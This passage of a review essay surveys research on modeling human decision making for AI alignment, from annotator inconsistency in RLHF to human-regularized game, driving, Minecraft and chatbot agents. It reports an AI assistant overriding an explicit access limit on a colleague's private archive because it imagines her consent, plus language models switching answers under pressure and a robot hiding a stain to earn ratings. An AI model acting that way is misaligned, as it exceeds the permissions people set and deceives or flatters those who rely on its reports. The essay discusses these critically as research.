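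If she was certain that the rug was clean, her rating would contain no information about stains. The system could still learn how much she dislikes stains from trips where she saw the spill, if it assumes that a hidden stain matters to her as much as a visible one. Lang and Forré work out when such ambiguity remains. They also show that the belief model doesn't have to be exact if it is flexible enough to cover the evaluator's real beliefs and values. Since nobody can write down everything an evaluator might believe about a long piece of work by an AI, they suggest adapting a large AI model to imitate evaluators and reading the beliefs from its internal activity. This preliminary proposal would be most valuable for work that people can't check themselves, but that is also where researchers would find it hardest to confirm that the model had identified the beliefs correctly.

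### Annotators who miss a swap

Every method so far assumes that the annotator has a preference to measure, which psychologists have doubted for decades. In "choice blindness" experiments, people choose which of two faces they find more attractive, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. They notice only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they miss one, they often explain in detail why they chose the face they had rejected.

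In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, a page showed them the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a correct explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When the page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

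The result doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless. The swap came after the choice, whereas in ordinary RLHF the first click is the label. The page showed only one answer, so a participant could have had a real preference and forgotten the wording. Some justifications described the answer that the participant had originally chosen. Earlier studies that Wu cites provide stronger evidence. People who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to prefer it later, so the false report changed their preference.

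Wu also measured the damage unreliable labels could do by reversing some of the labels in a public RLHF dataset. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for better and worse answers. For a larger model, this took about 33%. Developers usually check accuracy, but reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors on close pairs, where annotators are probably least sure, did far more harm than the same number of errors on easy pairs.

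Replacing the annotators with language models brings other problems. In a calm tone, Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always objected, while the rest accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Most of the models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may resist better.

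### Preferences that people invent on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more broadly that annotators often have no settled view. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated the same political questions months later. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion from people who construct one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They treat faults in the question as a separate problem. For example, if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their ratings measure different things.

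The researchers looked for these problems in two existing datasets. In the first, people sometimes rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases where such scores differed by at least 15 points. In their judgment, 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected an opinion made up on the spot. Because they selected inconsistent cases, these figures don't show how common the problem is.

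The second dataset contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a rewording of the same request.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. A chatbot trained on the remaining ratings could therefore learn to refuse different requests.

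The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. Somebody who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent because her ratings have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing people also changes whose values count, and a person who changes her mind about a hard case may have thought about it more than someone who never does. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

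Defenders of ordinary RLHF can accept most of these findings. If a person picks A in 75% of contexts, defenders can treat this as a weak preference for A, which is what the Bradley-Terry model represents. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for opinions formed on the spot, but object that it fails when the person has no opinion or when the picks follow something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. Averaging over more people removes random errors but keeps any error that most of them share.

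Existing statistical methods can add parameters for each annotator and each question, which would help with annotators who are merely careless or severe. But separating these sources of variation requires repeated or reworded questions, which most large RLHF datasets lack. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, carelessness alone also doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

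Repeating questions costs money, but a trainer can repeat just a small sample. Annotators could also be allowed to say they have no preference, an option that considerably changes the pattern of answers in opinion surveys. Developers can avoid the problem on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and code. But people still have to judge which requests are harmful and which advice is kind, and their answers seem least stable on these questions.

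## Agents that decide in human-like ways, and the biases they copy

A designer can also build a model of human decision making into the agent itself, so that its choices resemble a person's. The usual reason is that people around the agent expect human behaviour. For example, a household robot that meets its owner in a narrow hallway can pass her on either side, as long as it picks the side she expects. The main objection is that the agent may copy people's mistakes too.

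### Staying close to human choices

The simplest way to get human-like choices is imitation, which means training a network to predict what people do and then following its predictions. Such agents are often weaker than the people they copy. For example, in Maia, a family of chess networks trained on online games, the version that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. Agents that learn only by playing against themselves can become very strong, but they may settle on conventions that no person shares.

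Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. It starts from a policy τ that imitates people and an estimate Q(a) of the value of each action. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the value the agent can expect. The second is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the human one, and λ sets the price of departing from human behaviour. The policy that maximises this is

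π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ)

The agent divides each action's value by λ, takes the exponential, multiplies the result by the human probability of that action, and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

Suppose people choose a poor action, worth 0, 80% of the time and a better one, worth 1, 20% of the time. With λ at 1, the products are 0.8 for the poor action and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for the better one, so the agent picks the better action 40% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the better action's product rises to 1.48, and the agent picks it 65% of the time. At a λ of 1, copying people exactly would score 0.2 on the objective. Always picking the better action would score −0.61, a reward of 1 minus a divergence penalty of 1.61. Picking it 40% of the time scores 0.30, the highest possible.

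If the human policy gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 1/λ. piKL therefore adds a starting preference for what people usually do to Boltzmann rationality. The agent will also never take an action that has zero probability under the human policy, however valuable that action is.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an established search method that makes approximately the same trade-off, although it measures the divergence in the other direction. Strong players plan ahead, so adding search to the imitation networks made them better at predicting human moves. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The agents with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without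 it.

They tested piKL itself on the version of Diplomacy without conversation. In this board game, seven players compete for territory, move at the same time and need one another's support. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without a human policy, so a slight pull toward human play made it stronger. The opponents were all programs, though many imitated people.

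*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added reinforcement learning and tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, against people. The tournament had 62 human players and 200 games, each played anonymously by one agent and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. An earlier agent that learned without human data was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

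When planning, Diplodocus uses a higher λ for other players, which assumes that they stick fairly closely to human habits, but it then plays with a low λ itself. It can therefore anticipate human habits without following them as closely.

Later chess programs keep the human policy but add different things to it. Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts how long a person would think about a position and searches longer when that time is longer. Against online players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 rating points, a gap that gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%.

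*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates human habit from calculation. The newest Maia network proposes 16 moves that a person might consider, a conventional chess engine evaluates them, and a small third network adjusts Maia's probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%, but the improvement was tiny for players rated between 2500 and 2800. The gain was largest where the move Maia rated most likely failed because of a tactic and the player avoided that move, so the engine was adding calculation that the players had done and Maia lacked.

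Matilda's data also show how hard it is becoming to find purely human behaviour to copy. In the raw records for players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the data came from declared chess programs or from accounts the website had flagged for breaking its rules. A model of human play trained on these raw records would have learned mostly from machines. Carlson removed the programs and flagged accounts, which left 105 players in the test at that level.

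### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, have their own goals but rely on conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The simulated drivers practised with copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 63 years. Some also received a penalty, as in piKL, for diverging from a network that imitated human drivers.

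The researchers then tested each agent in recorded human traffic, using 10,000 situations it had not seen. The table also includes a leading imitation method that did not train agents against copies of themselves.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
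| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly helped. The remaining crashes were also milder. Agents trained without human data rushed through narrow gaps, while those trained with it kept their distance and gave way at junctions. The reward function did not specify any of this behaviour, so the more cautious driving came from the human data.

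The recorded drivers in the test could not react to the agent, so nobody knows how real drivers would respond to it. This matters for an agent meant to get on with people. In the 200 most difficult situations, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% even with the human data.

*SPACeR* (2025) had taken a similar approach, using a much larger traffic model to reward the agent for human-like driving. Cornelisse and colleagues show that a small network and very little data can be enough.

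### Agents with human-like memory

Other designers start from a theory of why people act as they do, instead of only copying their actions. An instance-based learning agent, for example, chooses based on remembered outcomes that fade with time. In *Credit Assignment*, Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023) compared such agents with people and with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in mazes with four targets of different value. Each person or agent had 40 rounds in the same maze. The best target was one step further away than the nearest alternative in the simple mazes and four steps further in the complex ones.

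The agents differed in how and when they learned from a route. The memory agent waited until it reached a target, then stored the target's full value for every step it had taken. The Q-learning agent updated its estimate after each step, using the immediate reward (here a small penalty for moving) plus the estimated value of the best next step. A hybrid agent stored Q-learning-style estimates in a human-like memory. The table shows the share of rounds that ended at the best target and, in brackets, the share that also took a shortest path there.

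| | Simple mazes | Complex mazes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% (66%) | 48% (43%) |
| Memory agent | 80% (14%) | 73% (37%) |
| Hybrid | 68% (49%) | 62% (44%) |
| Q-learning | 67% (46%) | 61% (40%) |

The memory agent found the best target most often but usually wandered on the way. It wandered because its learning rule gives a pointless detour that ends at the target as much credit as a direct step. People hardly ever wandered when they found the target. But they reached the best target much less often in the complex mazes, whereas the memory agent did nearly as well there as in the simpler ones.

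The agent built on a theory of human memory therefore lacked both a strength and a weakness that people have. In the simple mazes, though, its rate of finding the best target rose over the rounds much as people's did, while Q-learning started far behind and caught up later. People had seen an outline of the maze, which the agents had not. But when the researchers took the outline away from a second group of people, the gap between people and the agents widened, with that group finding the best target in only 24% of complex rounds.

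A memory agent's behavior also depends on the memories its designers give it. *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026) describes an agent that managed a simulated subway flood. The researchers had filled its memory with more complex scenarios to represent an operator who puts safety first. When the water was low, people let passengers through to earn points, while the agent held back. Its decisions matched theirs 39% of the time in the first episode and 59% by the fourth, as it accumulated milder experiences. Its initial caution was a bias that came from the designers' choice of memories, not from the people in the study.

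### Cognitive models as templates for language agents

Many current agents combine several language models, and a developer has to decide what each one does and which outputs it receives. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) propose taking these designs from cognitive science and older AI methods, because both fields have already divided many tasks into steps. They define a template as a diagram without loops. Each point is a language model or a tool such as a search engine, and each arrow shows text passing from one to the next.

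One example is a planner based on theories of the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning. It has six modules, one each for breaking up the task, proposing actions, checking for errors, predicting each action's result, evaluating that result and coordinating the other modules. The planner did well on puzzles that take many steps. Another agent helps people decide what to say. It collects advice, drafts several messages, describes the likely listeners, simulates their reactions and picks the best draft. This process follows a theory that speakers choose their words by imagining how others will take them. Human judges preferred the agent's suggestions to those of simpler versions.

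Liu and colleagues say that such templates make agents more interpretable, but they do not measure this. The claim is plausible for the messages between modules. If a plan fails, a developer can read them to see whether the predictor forecast the wrong outcome or the error checker missed the mistake. But each module contains a language model that is as hard to interpret as any other, and calling it an error checker doesn't ensure that it checks for errors. Cognitive Emulation set a stricter standard, because it also aimed to account for the computation inside each step.

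The practical advantage may also shrink. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many templates for splitting a problem into parts predate reasoning models, which can often do this unaided. Some developers now let AI systems search for agent designs. Liu and colleagues reply that cognitive models would still give such a search a good starting point, and they expect the search to rediscover some of these models.

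### Shortcuts to a fair agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Sydney Levine and colleagues apply the idea of sensible shortcuts to moral decisions. Contractualism is the view that the right action is the one everybody affected would agree to under fair conditions. An AI system can rarely gather these people and let them negotiate, so the paper proposes that it approximate the agreement as people do, by following a rule in familiar cases and imagining the negotiation in unusual ones.

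To make this precise, they measure an arrangement's mutual benefit by multiplying together what each person gains from it. If two people gain 2 and 3, the product is 6. If they gain 1 and 5, the total is higher but the product is only 5, so this measure favours the more even split. The system then chooses the method of deciding, m, that maximises

expected (product of everyone's gains under m) − (cost of using m)

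Imagining a negotiation takes effort, including computation and asking people for information. It is worthwhile when the improvement in the outcome outweighs that effort, which is more likely when the stakes are high.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models from 2025 on 240 dilemmas for AI agents. In one, an assistant needs an old work email to save a product launch, but the email is in a colleague's private archive. The assistant knows it should not search private archives, and the colleague, Chloe, is travelling and unreachable. A successful launch would secure her job and earn her team a bonus. The researchers judged that the assistant should retrieve the email because Chloe would agree if asked. One of the models, DeepSeek R1, refused to retrieve it when given no guidance or when told to follow rules. It agreed when told to imagine a negotiation or to choose between the two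 methods.

Across all the dilemmas, models that imagined a negotiation were nearly always accurate but produced the most text. Models that chose their own method fell in between. They mostly applied rules to easy cases and imagined a negotiation in hard ones, which kept their accuracy high with less text. The smallest model benefited most.

These results show that a language model can adjust its effort to the case when someone tells it how. They are weak evidence that its moral judgements are good, because the researchers decided which answers were correct, and in every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule. A model could do well by learning that rules can be broken when enough money is at stake.

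The Chloe case also shows why this flexibility is risky. The assistant overrides an explicit limit on its access because it has imagined her consent, and she is not there to correct it. If it misjudges her, she may never find out. The same reasoning would help it see that an "emergency vehicles only" sign probably doesn't exclude a doctor's car on the way to an accident. Designers could let an agent interpret such rules but forbid it to reinterpret the limits on its own access.

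### Representing, copying and adopting a bias

An agent may or may not repeat human errors, depending on how it uses its model of human decision making. It can correct for a human bias, copy the bias into its own decisions, or adopt the same shortcut people use because that shortcut suits its own circumstances.

If the robot in the earlier example spilled the woman's coffee on its first day, her memory of the spill has faded, and she sends the robot even though fetching the coffee herself would be better on average. A robot that models her fading memory can predict this choice and won't conclude that she has stopped caring about spills. But if its own memory fades the same way, it will overrate its own trips and set off when it should suggest that she go. If the robot got a better gripper after the first day, however, the old spill is weak evidence about the next trip, and giving it less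 weight is right. The same equation can therefore describe an error or a sensible way of learning, depending on whether conditions change.

People's shortcuts also save human effort, but an AI system may find different things hard. For example, it may find it easier to run a long calculation than to ask its owner a question. An agent that adopts human shortcuts for good reason should therefore make the comparison Levine and colleagues suggest using the effort each option requires of the agent, and it will sometimes reject a shortcut that makes sense for a person.

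The piKL formula shows which human errors an imitating agent will keep. If people prefer the worse of two actions by four to one, the agent will favour the better one only if its advantage is greater than λ ln 4, or 0.69 when λ is 0.5. The agent therefore tends to keep only the errors that lose little reward. If the reward function scores both actions equally, the agent keeps the human split of 80% to 20% exactly.

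The simulated drivers learned to give way, although nobody rewarded them for it, because they were penalised for departing from human behaviour. They would also learn to pass too close to cyclists if the human drivers did so and it rarely caused a crash. The penalty reinforces both courtesy and bad habits, so somebody has to judge which is which. Reward inference depends on the same judgement, which can't be made from behaviour alone.

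### Biases and habits that agents have picked up

Imitating many people can remove errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most of them share. If beginners at chess each go wrong in their own way, the most common move in a position may still be a good one. The weakest Maia networks appear to play better than the players they imitate when they always choose their most likely move. The strongest networks fell short of the players they imitate, probably because averaging doesn't supply the planning that stronger players do.

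The simulated drivers copied people's pace as well as their driving style. With the human data, they took an average of 64 time steps to finish, compared with 38 without it. This is a large loss in speed, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that people want to arrive on time, not as early as possible, so the slower driving may reflect a preference that the reward function left out. The agents also drove off the road more often, which is harder to defend. People rarely do that, so the increase probably came from flaws in the imitation network rather than from its human examples. The trained agents still performed far better than the imitation network itself, so reinforcement learning had corrected many of its errors.

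When annotators share an error of reasoning, a model trained on their labels can make that error more often than they do. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, three quarters of the labels favoured a biased answer, and after ordinary training the language model gave that answer nearly every time, because training pushed it towards whichever answer earned more reward. The annotators were simulated, so the result shows what would happen if real annotators were that consistently wrong.

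Centaur copied people more faithfully, reproducing their mix of players who plan and players who just repeat choices that were rewarded. Psychologists want that from a simulation, but a company that used Centaur to make decisions would get some that were made without planning.

### What human-like choice costs

Acting like humans did not hurt the agents' performance in Diplomacy and prevented crashes on the simulated roads, because success there depended on what other people expected. Success in many other tasks doesn't depend on those expectations. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Restricting an agent to human-like choices in such work may rule out some of the best options.

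The loss is greatest for ideas that people would hardly ever have. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.5, an action that people choose one time in five needs an advantage of 0.69 before the agent prefers it, while one that people would choose one time in a million needs an advantage of 6.9. An unusual way to speed up a program could be a clear improvement and still have too small an advantage for the agent to prefer it. Lowering λ reduces the loss, but it also makes the agent less predictable, and predictability was the reason for copying people.

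A designer can limit the drawbacks of human-likeness by requiring it only where people need to predict what the agent will do. A self-driving car could plan its route with an exact algorithm and follow human driving customs at junctions. A coding agent could use any method to search for a faster program, since tests can check the result, but follow human conventions for organising code and asking for permission.

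This works less well for decisions that nobody can test, such as where a city should put its hospitals. An unfamiliar plan might be better than any a person would draw up, or it might contain a mistake no person would make, and the people responsible would struggle to tell which. They might reasonably accept a somewhat worse plan that they could understand. How much worse is unknown, because the experiments in games and traffic measured performance, not whether people could spot an agent's mistakes.

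## Simulated people as training partners

The simulated drivers that learned to give way practised for the equivalent of about 63 years, far longer than a household would tolerate a robot in training. A robot can practise with simulated people instead, but it learns whatever works with them, so the choice of simulated person matters as much as the choice of reward function. The easiest partner to create is a copy of the agent itself, which never gets distracted and always follows the agent's own plan. Training with such copies has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it prepares a robot poorly for sharing a kitchen with people.

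### Partners who never make mistakes

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why. Expecting perfect play is safe in the competitive game, because the agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points and gets 7 if its opponent blunders. The same expectation is risky in the cooperative game, where both players receive the same score. The agent chooses a move that leads to 8 points if its partner responds correctly, but only 1, the worst score in the game, if the partner blunders.

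Another problem is that agents can develop private conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens. One was so cramped that the cooks easily collided, and in another neither cook could make a soup alone.

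For each kitchen, the researchers collected 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people, split the games into two groups and trained an imitation network on each. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a real person in the tests. The researchers then compared an agent that practised with itself, an agent from a population of three that practised together, and an agent that practised with the first network.

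The two agents trained without human play scored very well with partners like themselves. When paired with the stand-in, they struggled to match a network trained only to imitate people, while the agent trained with a human model did much better. Human mistakes lower the best score any partner can reach, but they explain only part of the two agents' shortfall, because an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored far higher.

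Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it scored more with a person than two people did together. These results exclude games in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained with itself narrowly missed significance. People also get in the way in real households, so the second analysis may be more realistic.

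The agents' behaviour suggests where the advantage came from. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with agents like themselves acted as if everybody would walk round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a human model usually let the person choose the direction when it was carrying onions. In another kitchen, the agent trained with itself used only one of two pots, and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other.

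People also learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which probably explains why the differences were smaller than in simulation. The imitation network couldn't adapt, so the agent that trained with it never learned to take advantage of a partner who does. A cognitive model of learning could in principle provide a training partner that adapts.

Perhaps the agent needed only an unpredictable training partner, not necessarily a human one. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the population of three agents had provided some variety without solving the problem, but they did not rule it out. Later work suggests that enough variety helps a great deal. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. One agent, which had learned to handle partners with deliberately different conventions, scored higher on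 average with the participants than an expert human partner did.

But training with partners who cook in different ways doesn't prepare an agent for people who want to cook different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes in a kitchen that has both. An agent trained with varied partners who all aimed for the highest score ignored this preference and put onions in the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding partners with their own preferences to the training pool, even preferences that lower the score.

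### Assistance games

The agent that spoiled the soup assumed that its partner wanted what its own reward function scored. An assistance game removes this assumption. The person and the assistant share one reward function, but at the start only the person knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built the first assistants that could play such games on a large scale. The players try to maximise

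expected Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the state at time t, h_t is the person's action, a_t is the assistant's action and γ is the discount factor. The reward R also depends on θ, which describes the person's goal. Only her policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's policy can depend on everything both players have done so far.

An assistance game gives the assistant different incentives than RLHF does. Under RLHF, a robot that hides a coffee stain may earn a good rating from its owner, but in an assistance game it gains nothing by hiding the stain, because the reward depends on what she wants, not what she believes. The assistant also has a reason to watch her or ask when it is unsure of her goal. To learn from her actions, however, it needs a model of how she chooses them, as in any reward inference. Once the designer has fixed that model, training the assistant means finding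 the best response to it.

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which gemstone the person wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues created one with more than 10^400 possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake. Some help, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, while other help, such as adding the final decorations, requires a lot.

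A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this game. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong and lost it a point, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers raised its contribution to 7% of the house by rewarding only its own actions and adding a training signal for placing correct blocks. But they warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

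Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It uses a neural network with four outputs:

- the probability of taking each action the assistant could take
- the total reward to expect from this point on
- the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

The first two outputs come from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero must be given the rules and the score, but an assistant isn't given which blocks will score or what the person will do next, so the other two outputs estimate both.

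Before acting, the assistant searches through possible futures. It tries a promising action, draws a human action from the fourth output and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals given by the third output. It repeats this for later steps and favours the actions that led to the highest totals. If the network gives an 80% chance that a spot should hold a brick, placing one there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40%, it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's moves reveal more about the goal.

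After each batch of games, training adjusts the network's outputs to match the actions favoured by the search, the rewards that followed, the real blueprint and the person's real moves. An extra term keeps the network's predictions from shifting too far towards the houses it was trained on most recently. Removing this term cut the assistant's contribution from 25% of the house to 18%, and removing all memory of earlier moves cut it to zero.

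The full version of the assistant built 27% of the house when working with a simulated person on new houses. The pair finished 80% of the house, up from 71% for the simulated person alone, and the simulated person placed or removed 158 blocks instead of 200. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during use.

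### Eight models of a builder

These results came from a single simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues next asked which kind of simulated person produces the best assistant. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half, the builder worked alone, and in the other half, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint.

They compared eight human models. Two were trained without the recordings to earn as much reward as possible, one of them with added randomness that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were imitation networks, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The last three added planning to each of these networks using piKL, which balances reward against closeness to human habits. The table shows the two reward maximisers and the imitation and piKL models trained on all 18 sessions. As in the tests of Centaur,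 the prediction score is the average of −ln(p), here for the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction score | House finished in 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
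| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximisers were very poor models of people. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would have scored 9.9, and the roughly Boltzmann-rational model did worse than that. It must have assigned high probability to moves that people did not make, and a lower rationality parameter would probably have improved its score. It also built much too fast, finishing 79% of the house in three minutes, when people had finished 25%.

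Imitation predicted people best, and its score corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for each action. But it built too slowly, because small errors led it into situations the recordings did not cover, where it made more errors. Planning corrected much of this and barely affected the predictions. The researchers tried three settings for the balance between reward and habit. One built faster than people and another more slowly, and they kept the one in between. The close match to human speed partly reflects that choice, so it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

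They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with models that combined imitation and planning did best. This extends the lesson from Overcooked, which compared training with and without a human model, by ranking several imperfect models of people.

In the final test, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation and with a human expert, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the new assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The way it handled corrections impressed participants. When it had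 built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the others.

The rating of 1.7 is weak evidence about imitation in general. The assistant that received it first learned to predict builders from 10,000 simulated sessions, but it learned how to help from only nine sessions of a human expert. Chatbots imitate far more examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full RLHF, which would have required people to judge single steps such as a move to the left.

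Like Centaur, the winning human model predicts behavior without explaining it. It combines a record of what builders did with a search for what would earn points, but doesn't represent what they remember, notice or believe. This may not matter for building houses, because participants had a blueprint in front of them, had little to forget, and never changed their minds about the house. An assistant that helps someone plan for retirement would have to deal with changing wishes and false beliefs, and 18 recordings would not be enough to cover them.

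### Chatbots that play the user

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The two players' messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had achieved it. An assistant scored on a whole conversation has an incentive to ask what the user means before answering. The designer still needs a simulated user, usually a chatbot told to act like a person.

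A chatbot playing a customer is an idealized partner, like the perfect cook. Developers train chatbots to be clear and cooperative, so the simulated customer tends to say exactly what it wants and answer every question. Real people leave things out, get impatient and rephrase requests confusingly.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for the people who use the finished assistant. They trained copies of one small language model (3 billion parameters), changing only the simulated user between copies. Each simulated user had a goal hidden from the assistant, and conversations lasted up to five rounds. Two other language models, which were given the goal, then scored the assistant.

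One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. A second started each conversation with a real person's first message, and a third received a personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was the same underlying model, trained on messages people had typed in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat that they had kept out of training. They also tested two of the assistants with 283 people. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one, where 50% means no improvement.

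| Simulated user in training | WildBench | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing with a personality | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with a more realistic simulated user produced an assistant that people preferred. Training with the ordinary role-player did not make people more likely to prefer the assistant, although the assistant learned to score better with that role-player. In a direct comparison, people preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

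Larger language models were not better at role-playing users. When Suh and colleagues replaced a 14-billion-parameter role-player with newer models of up to 32 billion, the assistant's success on WildBench stayed between 60% and 63%. With simulated users trained on real messages, the assistant's success rose from 68% to 75% as the simulators grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. This fits the idea that better chatbots are better at being helpful, which is not the skill needed to imitate a user.

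The benefit also depended on the task. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-player, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. What makes a story good depends on what the user had in mind, while the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on who asked for it. The overall gain with real people was modest, and stronger assistants may gain more or less because the one tested was a small model.

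### How far simulated users are from real ones

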